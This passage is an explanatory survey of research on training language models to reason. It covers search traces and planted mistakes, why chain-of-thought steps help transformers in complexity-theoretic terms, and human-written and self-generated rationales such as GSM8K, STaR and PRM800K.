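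### Stream of Search

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether mistakes make good training data. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target. To reach 43 from 2, 4, 5 and 9, a player might try 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 × 4 = 56, find that 56 and 2 don't make 43, and go back. A route that works is 9 × 5 = 45, then 4 ÷ 2 = 2, then 45 − 2 = 43.

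Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded their attempts at 500,000 problems, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of the attempts succeeded. They trained one small model on these records and another on the best solution to each problem. The model trained on the search records solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on the best solutions, even though it had seen far fewer correct answers. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve.

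This comparison favours the model that searches, which can try many routes in one answer while the other model gets one attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) therefore gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. The model trained on clean solutions could use its share to make many separate attempts, and got credit if any of them was right. It then did better than the backtracking model at Countdown but worse at Sudoku.

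In Countdown, the backtracking model had copied its teacher's inefficient search, while the other model had found shorter ways to reach the answer on its own. Cutting one intermediate step from each training record made the backtracking model about as good as the other one. Separate attempts also depend on a quick way to recognise the right answer, which exists for puzzles but not for most writing.

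Qin and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning consistently improved the backtracking model and led it to new search strategies, but had mixed effects on the other model. The search records may therefore have been more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning than as a finished method.

Complete records can be too long to train on. Gandhi and colleagues stopped at four numbers because a search with five could run to 60,000 tokens, far more than their model could take in at once. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Gandhi's team kept the records short by using programs that skipped parts of the search, which meant the programs solved fewer problems.

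### Planting mistakes in solutions

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested training data in which mistakes are followed immediately by corrections. They used a program to generate school-style math problems, such as finding how many backpacks are in each room of an imaginary school. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to work out the quantities in a suitable order. Models most often go wrong by starting on a quantity before they have the numbers it depends on.

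Ye and colleagues planted this mistake in the training solutions. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability, the program named a quantity that the solver could not yet compute, then inserted a marker meaning "go back". Models trained from scratch on these solutions did better than models trained on the same number of tokens of clean solutions, even though they were trained on fewer problems. On the hardest problems in one set, planting mistakes at a rate of 50% raised accuracy from 78% to 94%.

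The planted mistakes mostly didn't teach the models to make mistakes, because they were spread over many possibilities. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and the program plants a mistake half the time. Each correct continuation then has a probability of about 25%, and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still be right. At a planting rate of 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

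Noticing a mistake was much easier than repairing it. A small addition to a model trained only on clean solutions could detect this kind of error 99% of the time. But when Ye and colleagues used the detector to make the model try again, accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about two points. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters on corrected mistakes did not help much either. Fine-tuning the whole model worked, but took as much computation as training on the corrections from the start.

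### Other people's mistakes and a model's own

Later work found that learning to correct planted mistakes doesn't necessarily help a model correct real ones. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. Multiplication improved little or not at all, while Sudoku improved by about ten points for two of the three models.

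They then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and others were real mistakes made by a version of the same model that had trained only on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Noticed planted errors | Noticed real errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the model corrected only 40% of the real errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. It sometimes wrote an apology and then repeated the same wrong step.

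The planted errors resembled real ones. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors at each place where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, they reproduced the model's exact mistake at least 95% of the time. But the planted errors appeared in different contexts from the model's own. A likely explanation is that a random slip looks wrong to the model because it would not have made that mistake there, while its own mistakes occur where they look right. This is a version of the problem that DAgger addresses, since the learner needs corrections in the situations its own actions lead to.

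A different obstacle is that models may fail to correct an error even when they are able to. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. A model would correct a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but it might leave the same statement uncorrected in its own answer. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer.

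Tsui traces this to the data used for fine-tuning. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the gap by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. But most of these errors were planted, and adding "Wait" doesn't help much if the model can't see what is wrong. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and showed them to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4% to 11%.

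*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found the same gap between trying to correct and succeeding in a small Llama model fine-tuned on answers that start off topic, admit the error and then return to the question. The more of these answers the model was trained on, the more often it tried to correct itself, but its success rate did not rise. The test may have been too harsh to show an improvement, because the researchers kept pushing the model's internal activity off topic while it tried to recover.

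### Proposals to keep the failures

A reader commenting on Fortnow's post at Computational Complexity recalled Terence Tao saying several times that training AI to do research would require a database of failed attempts. In Patel's 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Tao said he suspected that Kepler had many ideas about the planets that he never published because they didn't fit. He also described how two mathematicians working together test an idea and modify it until they have "systematically mapped out what doesn't work and what does work". AIs at the time started each session with no memory of their last attempt, so they couldn't build up such a map.

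Tao also saw failures as a way to measure how good AI tools are. AI had by then helped to solve about 50 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in systematic trials a tool succeeded on only 1% or 2% of the problems it tried. He wanted standard sets of problems so that people need not rely on companies that publish only their successes.

The mathematician Eduardo Sontag proposes keeping the whole tree of a research project in a formal language such as Lean, including false conjectures, counterexamples and proofs that broke down. Someone who wondered whether a theorem survives without one of its assumptions could then look up who had tried to remove it and exactly where they failed. (Sontag has tried teaching undergraduates through natural approaches that don't work. Their evaluations complained that "the professor makes lots of mistakes.")

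Keeping such records takes little extra work for AI agents, because their work already exists as text. *Symposium* (2026) suggests that scientific agents publish everything to a shared record, including dead ends and preliminary findings. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, tested whether such records help. They gave two copies of an agent the same starting solution to each of five machine-learning tasks. One copy also got a polished write-up, and the other got a structured record that included earlier agents' failed attempts.

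The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it took 9 minutes to settle on an approach that the other agent took more than six hours to notice. On another, the agent without the record tried a known dead end after 19 minutes, gave up on it, and tried it again five and a half hours later, having forgotten the first attempt.

But the agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On the other two, it worked through the ideas in the record, while the agent without it found better ones elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with an older, weaker model, the record helped on both. They suggest labelling each failure with the model that produced it, since a better model might succeed with the same idea. The agents only read these records during the task, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers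 trained models on them.

### Whether human failures are worth collecting

Another commenter on Fortnow's post objected that failures are too varied to learn from, since things that are not cats, unlike cats, have almost nothing in common. That would be a serious problem if a model had to learn every way of being wrong, but in practice people and models make some mistakes far more often than others. Wu and colleagues covered nearly all of their models' multiplication errors with six simple rules, and the training still failed, so variety was not the obstacle there.

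Fortnow's doubt that people can explain their own thinking is harder to answer. A counterexample shows exactly why a conjecture is wrong, as Sontag says, but mathematicians drop many ideas that seem unpromising without refuting them. A camera would record that they dropped an idea, but not why. With enough recordings, a model might learn which ideas experts tend to drop, but it would also copy their errors of judgement, as the Countdown model copied its teacher's wasteful search.

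The strongest reason not to collect human mistakes as training data is that a model can produce its own. Wu and colleagues' evidence suggests that these are the mistakes it needs to learn from, and in mathematics a proof checker can reject a bad proof without an expert's help. Models trained by reinforcement learning often begin to backtrack without a human example of the particular mistake. Reinforcement learning may also repair some of the harm done by training on flawed examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions with different amounts and kinds of planted error, and reports that reinforcement learning undid the damage.

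Records of human failures are more valuable as training data when attempts are slow or can't be checked automatically. A model can try thousands of proofs in the time a chemist needs for one failed synthesis, so old laboratory notebooks may be more worth collecting than mathematicians' scrap paper.

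## Why writing intermediate steps helps a language model

A language model makes one pass through its network for each token. The pass has the same number of stages whether the token is the "of" in "University of" or the result of a long calculation, so the model can't pause before a difficult token the way an author can spend an hour on a sentence before typing its first word.

Suppose that a document contains the line

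$$48{,}317 \times 92{,}764 = 4{,}482{,}078{,}188.$$

Its author probably used a calculator, or worked from right to left on scrap paper. A model that has reached the equals sign has to write the answer from left to right, so it writes the first digit before any visible working. That digit is easy to estimate, since 50,000 × 90,000 is 4.5 billion. The fifth is much harder. If the first number ended in 8 instead of 7, the answer would be 4,482,170,952, and the fifth digit would be 1 instead of 0. To get that digit right, the model needs to have done most of the multiplication, including the carries, without writing any of it down.

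On scrap paper, each part is easy. Multiplying 48,317 by the digits of 92,764 one at a time, from the right, and adding the appropriate zeros gives

$$193{,}268 + 2{,}899{,}020 + 33{,}821{,}900 + 96{,}634{,}000 + 4{,}348{,}530{,}000.$$

A model that writes the intermediate numbers first only has to do a little arithmetic for each new digit, because the earlier results are already written down. Finished text usually leaves these numbers out, so a model that imitates such text will go straight to the answer.

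### Scratchpads and prompts

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) found that language models could write realistic text in one pass but struggled to add large numbers or predict what a program would do. Training models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering greatly improved their performance on tasks ranging from long addition to running programs.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model could write out intermediate steps without extra training. In their method, chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few questions with worked solutions before the new question, and the model writes its own steps in the same style. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from about 18% to about 57% on a set of school maths problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got large improvements without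 examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, took two findings as a sign that the form of the steps matters at least as much as their content. Kojima's instruction helps the model without telling it how to solve the problem, and other researchers found that worked examples helped even when their steps were incorrect.

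### Results that need another pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each position, a layer combines information from the layer below at that position and earlier ones. Developers fix the number of layers before training, and information only moves up through them during a pass. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass.

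Suppose someone gives a language model a list of 1,000 shuffles of five cups and asks for the final order. A model that writes down the order after every shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time, while a model that answers immediately has to combine all 1,000 inside its layers. It could merge the shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, so for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for this method. Most theorists believe that no other method avoids this limit.

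### What a given number of steps adds

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, $n$. They define some classes using circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
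|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to $\log n$ | The five cups |
| L | A computer with working memory proportional to $\log n$ | Whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way streets |
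| NL | The same computer, if it can also make lucky guesses | The same question with one-way streets |
| P | A computer running for polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size, with a separate design for each input length | Everything in P, and more |

Each class includes all those above it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, located transformers among these classes. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for the problems that a transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, their main result includes the bounds

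$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\left(t(n)^2 + n^2\right).$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}$ counts the steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The tilde means that factors that grow only like powers of a logarithm are left out.

To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one token per step. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how this kind of construction works. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. The right-hand side reflects the computation needed to run a transformer, which looks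 back at all the earlier tokens for each new one.

For different numbers of steps, this gives:

- **None.** The transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, as earlier work had shown.
- **Logarithmic.** About ten or twenty steps for an input of 1,000 tokens add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer stays within L, and later work tightened this to TC⁰.
- **Linear.** With a number of steps proportional to the input, the transformer can follow any process that has a fixed number of states, including the five cups.
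- **Polynomial.** The transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a circuit of fixed depth can replace the intermediate steps in the logarithmic case. If a model writes ten symbols, each either 0 or 1, it can produce only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them at once and accept if any of them is the chain the model would have written and ends in "yes". This adds only two levels to the circuit's depth, so the depth stays fixed.

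A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a quadratic number is enough for the one-way streets problem, but for an input of 1,000 tokens that could mean a million tokens of working.

These results assume that the model stores numbers with precision that grows with $\log n$, which lets it count positions in long texts. Li and colleagues instead studied models that use a fixed number of bits per number, as real models do. Without intermediate steps, or with only logarithmically many, these models can solve only problems in AC⁰. With $T$ steps, they can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can, provided that the vectors representing tokens grow slowly with the input. With polynomially many steps, they can therefore solve every problem in P/poly.

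Li and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic versions of four tasks. Even a one-layer model learned to tell whether a list of bits contained an odd number of ones without writing steps. The other three tasks, which included combining shuffles and repeatedly squaring a number, appear to need serial computation. Models that wrote steps succeeded on them with only a few layers, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed.

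The first task lies outside AC⁰, so a model with fixed precision must fail on it once the inputs are long enough, but not necessarily at the lengths anyone tests. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so these theorems don't explain why models struggle to multiply large numbers in one pass. A short parallel method exists, but training may not find it.

### Proofs and conjectures in late 2026

Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰ and that the cup problem lies outside AC⁰, so a linear number of steps provably adds power to a model with fixed precision. For a model with logarithmic precision, the claim that the cup problem requires written steps depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Similarly, the claim about one-way streets assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰.

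These conjectures still seem to be open. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ruled out even TC⁰ = P, which would mean that fixed-depth circuits could solve any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. The October paper on scaffolds still assumes that NL is not in TC⁰. November's proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the conjectures, because it concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers.

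Few theorists expect the conjectures to fail, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. He lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

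A theorem from November 2026 avoids these conjectures. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}\left(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\right).$$

For example, a transformer with $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve some problems that no transformer can solve with $n$ steps.

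The proof starts from the classical result that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Since transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, the same must be true of transformers if the difference in steps is large enough. For small differences, the proof assumes the opposite, that raising the number of steps from $r$ to $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ would not let transformers solve any more problems. Padding the inputs with meaningless symbols makes the same number of steps count as fewer relative to the input, which shows that raising it from $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ to $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ would not help either. Repeating this eventually contradicts the result for large differences.

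A model that is allowed to write $n$ steps can also write fewer, so slightly more than linearly many steps are strictly better than none. But the theorem doesn't cover fewer than $n$ steps, and it doesn't identify which problems need the extra steps, so the cups problem might not be one of them.

All these theorems are about what a model could do with the right internal numbers, not whether training will produce them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a less encouraging result by Kraus and colleagues about models that learn from short examples and then have to handle longer ones. With a finite alphabet and a standard way of marking positions, these models can reliably learn only problems in TC⁰, even when they write intermediate steps. If the cup problem is outside TC⁰, such a model will keep failing at some lengths, even though internal numbers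 that would solve the problem exist.

### Facts that never share a document

Steps also help with questions that need very little computation, so the limit on computation can't be the whole explanation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of asking for the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital but probably doesn't describe its climate, which is described on the page on Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the page on Paris.

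Here is a version with numbers. Let $a$ mean that a town stands on chalk, $b$ that its tap water is hard, and $c$ that its shops sell descaler. Geology pages discuss chalk and hard water, and household pages discuss hard water and descaler, but no document mentions both chalk and descaler. Suppose that 90% of chalk towns have hard water, and that shops sell descaler in 80% of towns with hard water and 10% of the rest. If chalk affects the shops only through the water, then

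$$p(c \mid a) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

A model that has never seen chalk and descaler together may ignore the chalk and give the overall rate instead. If half of all towns have hard water, that rate is

$$p(c) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45.$$

If the model writes a sentence about the water first, it will write "hard" nine times in ten and then give "descaler" a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it will write "soft" and give "descaler" a probability of 0.1. The average over many attempts is 0.73, although any single attempt gives either 0.8 or 0.1.

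Prystawski and colleagues proved a result of this kind for chains of variables in which the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. Their ideal learner is pulled slightly towards treating all values as equally likely. With no data on a distant pair, its direct answer is just 50:50 when there are two possible values. When it goes through the intermediate variables, its average answer is a mixture of the true probability and 50:50, which is always closer to the truth. If the truth has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture, for example, the chalk estimate is

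$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.684.$$

They also trained language models on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 linked variables. Every training sample showed the values of a few variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. The researchers tested how well the models predicted one member of such a pair from the other. Writing intermediate variables made the predictions more accurate, but only when each sample came from a small neighbourhood of the network. The predictions were about as accurate when the models generated their own intermediate variables as when the researchers chose them. Models that were trained on small neighbourhoods and wrote intermediate steps also needed much less data than models trained on all 100 variables at once.

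None of the training samples showed reasoning from one distant variable to another, yet the models could make the connection by writing down the variables in between. Finished text has much the same structure as those samples. Authors keep to their topic and editors cut digressions, so related facts often end up in separate documents. A model trained on finished text may therefore be able to draw conclusions that no author wrote, provided that the texts overlap enough to link the facts.

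But language is messier than these networks. Chalk might also affect what shops sell by attracting walkers, for example, and then the calculation through hard water would be wrong. A model also has to choose a useful intermediate fact from far more than 100 candidates.

### Gains outside mathematics

Both explanations imply that steps should help much more with some questions than with others. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the steps made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. For symbolic problems, passing the calculation to a separate program worked even better.

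Sprague's team studied prompts for models that would otherwise have answered directly. Many newer models write out long reasoning without being asked, so the prompt matters less. Researchers at the Wharton School, including Lennart Meincke and Ethan Mollick, reported in 2025 that asking such models to think step by step helped little and made them slower. The steps themselves may still have helped, because the models wrote them with or without the prompt.

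Language models now do much more working on mathematics problems before they answer. Aaronson (2026), in the *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* of his blog, reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems before releasing it in October. The model solved roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours of heavy computation for each one it solved.

Evidence from other subjects is still mixed. In Rakshit and colleagues' tests, when models reasoned before answering, their advice on everyday dilemmas mostly became less consistent with their stated values. A dilemma may have no long calculation to break up and no missing link between two documents.

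### Dots in place of steps

If steps help by giving a model more computation, their content might not matter. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested this by training small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. One of their tasks was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With the dots, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately.

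The dots contain no results, but each adds a position where the model can compute. A list of 12 items has 220 possible groups of three, and the extra positions let the model check many of them in parallel. Dots can't help in the same way with 1,000 shuffles, because a dot carries no information from the top layer back to the bottom. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under certain idealised assumptions, a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

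Pfau and colleagues found it hard to teach models to use the dots. Training on ordinary step-by-step solutions did not work, and the models needed examples whose written steps could be carried out in parallel. For a while, it seemed that commercial models did not benefit from filler. But in December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some recent ones, when made to answer maths problems without writing any working, did slightly better if the prompt contained filler or repeated the question.

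### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also feed its results back without turning them into words. A transformer's layers produce long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each position in the text. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model called Coconut to use its last hidden state directly as its next input. A looped transformer feeds back the hidden states for the whole text, running them through the same layers several times.

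(Researchers also call this latent thought, though here the thought is the model's and not a human author's.)

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic computation done with written steps, using no more loops than there were steps. If the number of loops or steps can grow only logarithmically with input length, looping is more powerful, under the usual conjectures. In the one-way streets example, the model can use the first loop to find which places are two streets apart, then combine those results in the second loop to find places up to four streets apart, then eight in the third. Ten loops cover routes of up to 1,024 streets because each loop updates the whole map, while ten written tokens record only ten small results.

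Practical versions have been slower to appear. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and found that it did better on reasoning tests when they let it loop more times. Such models are harder to train than models that write out their steps, partly because worked solutions are easy to find but nobody has examples of good hidden states to copy. People can also read written steps, although the steps may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

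### Useful steps that nobody would think

The steps in these proofs and experiments look little like human thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes the movements of an imaginary machine. Prystawski and colleagues' models write lines such as "X42=1", and Pfau's models write dots. People also do some of their work without words, as when a writer plans the next sentence while typing the current one.

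A transcript of someone's thoughts isn't necessarily good material for teaching a model to write intermediate steps. The person may leave out a result the model needs because it seemed too obvious to mention, yet include long, irrelevant digressions. For multiplication, a table of partial products might work better, even if no mathematician thinks that way.

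## Explanations and worked solutions written by people

Before language models could write useful steps, developers had to get them from people. Some already existed on exam-preparation websites, where students want to see how to do the questions they got wrong. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected 34,202 multiple-choice maths questions from such websites, each with an explanation of its answer. Crowdworkers then added another 70,318 by writing questions similar to existing ones. The collection became known as AQuA-RAT.

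Ling's team called the explanations rationales and compared them to the working that examiners require from students. In at least one, the writer tries option A, finds that it fails, and moves on to B, which shows a little of the search for an answer. Standard models of the time did no better than chance on these questions. The researchers' own model, which learned to turn rationales into small programs, got about twice as many right.

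In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) complained that too many AQuA-RAT problems followed templates and that the explanations had been poorly checked. Their team at OpenAI hired contractors to write GSM8K, 8,500 school maths problems with solutions in ordinary language, and told them to explain their work as much as possible. Other workers re-solved each problem, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the answer directly.

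### Where the five came from

In one GSM8K problem, Jeff and Brad share 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? Without its calculator markup, the contractor's solution reads:

> Brad gets 100/5 = 20 dollars.
> Jeff gets 20 × 4 = 80 dollars.

The number 5 isn't given in the problem, so a solver has to notice that Jeff's four shares and Brad's one make five. Many people would probably first divide 100 by 4, which gives Brad 25 dollars and Jeff 100, and then see that the total is 125 rather than 100. The solution leaves out both this mistake and the check that reveals it.

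Cobbe's largest fine-tuned model set up the right equation for this problem, 5*x* = 100, but wrote that *x* was 25 and gave Jeff all 100 dollars. In another attempt, a model of the same size explained where the 5 came from, then went from Brad's 20 dollars to the correct answer of 80 without writing out the last multiplication.

The contractor who wrote this solution had also written the problem, so they may well have started from the answer, like a teacher who chooses the roots of a quadratic before multiplying out the brackets. The AQuA-RAT crowdworkers sometimes changed only the numbers in a question and adjusted the rationale to match. A rationale is therefore a finished text too, because its writer knows the conclusion and leaves out whatever did not lead to it. The workers who solved the GSM8K problems again did start without the answers, but the team used only their final answers.

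Writing a rationale backwards from the answer is less of a problem in school arithmetic, where a learner mostly needs a clear account of the calculation. On harder problems, choosing the first step is often the hard part, and a rationale written this way gives no reason for the choice.

### A narrator's thoughts at $20,000 a story

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, tried to buy writing that was closer to the thinking itself. For its Visible Thoughts Project, MIRI (2021) wanted text adventures in which a narrator responds to a player's actions, with the narrator's thoughts written out before each passage. The thoughts had to help construct the story rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI hoped that a model trained on these adventures would produce readable thoughts that people could edit to change what happened next.

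In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a magical academy. In the narrator's notes, a student called Morven has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire, and the player's roommate recognises the voice but knows nothing about the zombie. The narrator gives the player only a remark from the roommate, who hopes Morven isn't about to burn the place down.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for the next hundred. A story would have about 1,000 steps, averaging 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of narration per step. MIRI estimated that a hundred stories would take one author 20 years. Writers could also include moments, absent from GSM8K's solutions, when the narrator ran out of ideas and had to back up.

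The first submission to meet the standard, in January 2022, was a partial story of 266 steps. MIRI closed the project in May 2024. According to MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter*, it had not produced the data set or found someone who could build an organisation to make it, and the field had moved on. By then, models would write out steps after seeing a few examples, or none.

Even a completed collection would have had some of the same weakness, because the writers were composing thoughts to meet a buyer's quality standard, and people have limited insight into how they write.

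### STaR, and deleting the hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to make rationales with very little human writing. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the method works like this:

1. Show the model a few questions with worked rationales, then give it thousands of questions for which you have only the answers. It writes a rationale and an answer for each.
2. Keep the rationales that led to the right answer.
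3. For each question the model got wrong, tell it the right answer and ask for a rationale again. If the new rationale reaches that answer, keep it but delete the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything you kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until it stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues tried this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 5.8% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

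The hints put the model in the same position as the author of an answer key. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $r$ the rationale, the model samples its first attempt from $p(r \mid x)$ and its hinted attempt from $p(r \mid x, y)$. So STaR mostly removes the human writer, but in its third step the model still reasons towards a known answer.

Filtering by the answer also lets through bad reasoning that happens to end well. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions and always gets those right, and guesses on the rest. With five options, one guess in five succeeds, so the share of kept rationales that are unsound is

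$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 32\%.$$

With yes-or-no questions the share rises to 54%, but if there are a thousand possible answers it is only about 0.2%. This is one reason the method suits arithmetic better than everyday knowledge. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that stayed on topic without supporting the answer, or simply asserted that the answer had the property in the question. (One of the human-written examples they used for the hints isn't much better. It explains that grapes go in a grocery cart before checkout because a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding groceries.)

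Crowdworkers preferred STaR's rationales to ones people had written for the same questions. The sample was only 50 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the human rationales came from an earlier crowdsourced collection. Zelikman and colleagues took the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, rather than as evidence that the model explained things as well as a person can.

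### Right answers and right steps

STaR gives a rationale full credit if its final answer is right. For Jeff and Brad, "100 − 4 × 5 = 80" would pass, although the subtraction makes no sense. A solution that correctly gave Brad 20 dollars but then made a mistake in the multiplication would fail, and the model would get no credit for the first step. Marking each step separately would avoid both problems, but it requires someone to judge the steps.

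Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on GSM8K. They trained one model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, which is STaR without the hints, and another on the contractors' solutions. In further tests, the second model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model, trained to score solutions, helped choose among them. One reward model had learned from final answers alone, and the other from both final answers and people's judgements of single steps.

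| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's own solutions, filtered by answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The human solutions hardly changed how often the model was right, but they seem to have made its reasoning sounder. The last column is noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault, and 31.7% if one was enough.

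More surprisingly, the reward model trained on answers did nearly as well as the one trained on steps. Its scores matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the answer labels it had learned from. Perhaps wrong steps in school arithmetic so rarely lead to the right number that checking the steps is the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this data set.

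In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for marking steps. They used harder, competition-style problems and released PRM800K, a data set of about 800,000 human labels on single steps of model-written solutions. The resulting system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The two studies don't really conflict, because Uesato's team had only 9,856 step labels and much easier problems. Unlike the earlier collections, PRM800K includes wrong steps, which models wrote and people marked without recording how they reached their verdicts.

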